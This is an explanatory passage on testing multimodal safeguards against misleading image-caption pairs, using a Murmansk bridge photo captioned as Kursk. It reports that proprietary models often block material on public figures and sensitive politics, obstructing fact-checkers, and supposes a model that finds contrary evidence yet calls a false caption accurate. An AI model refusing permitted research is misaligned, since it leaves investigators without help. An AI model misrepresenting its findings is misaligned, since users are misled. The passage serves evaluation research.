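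Like any other unimodal check, a safeguard that reviews the picture and the text separately can miss a misleading combination. A photograph of a wrecked bridge and a sentence about a bridge collapse in Kursk are each harmless alone but can mislead together. The hateful memes experiments of 2020 provide some evidence for reviewing image and text together, since the best joint model beat the combined scores of separate image and text models by about six points. Those models are too old to show how well current safeguards work.

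Even when a safeguard reviews the Murmansk photograph together with a request for a caption about Kursk, it can't determine where the picture came from unless it recognises the bridge or searches for it. A fair test of refusal would use pairs of requests with the same wording but different photographs, only one of which fits the caption. It would count both the misleading requests that a model refuses and the honest ones that it fulfils.

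Blocking sensitive subjects is a poor substitute for detecting misleading posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose Gemma 3 to prepare their fact-checking searches partly because large proprietary models often restrict material about public figures and sensitive politics. Such filters can obstruct people investigating misleading posts, and they might still miss a false caption about an uncontroversial subject, such as a railway bridge.

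Honesty towards the user needs a separate test that compares the model's answer with a record of what the model found, because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. A model that accepts the caption on the Murmansk photograph is mistaken if it found no earlier copy, but it is misleading the user if it found the page from June 2020 and still says the caption is accurate. MMPCBench takes a step in this direction by comparing models' reasoning with their answers.
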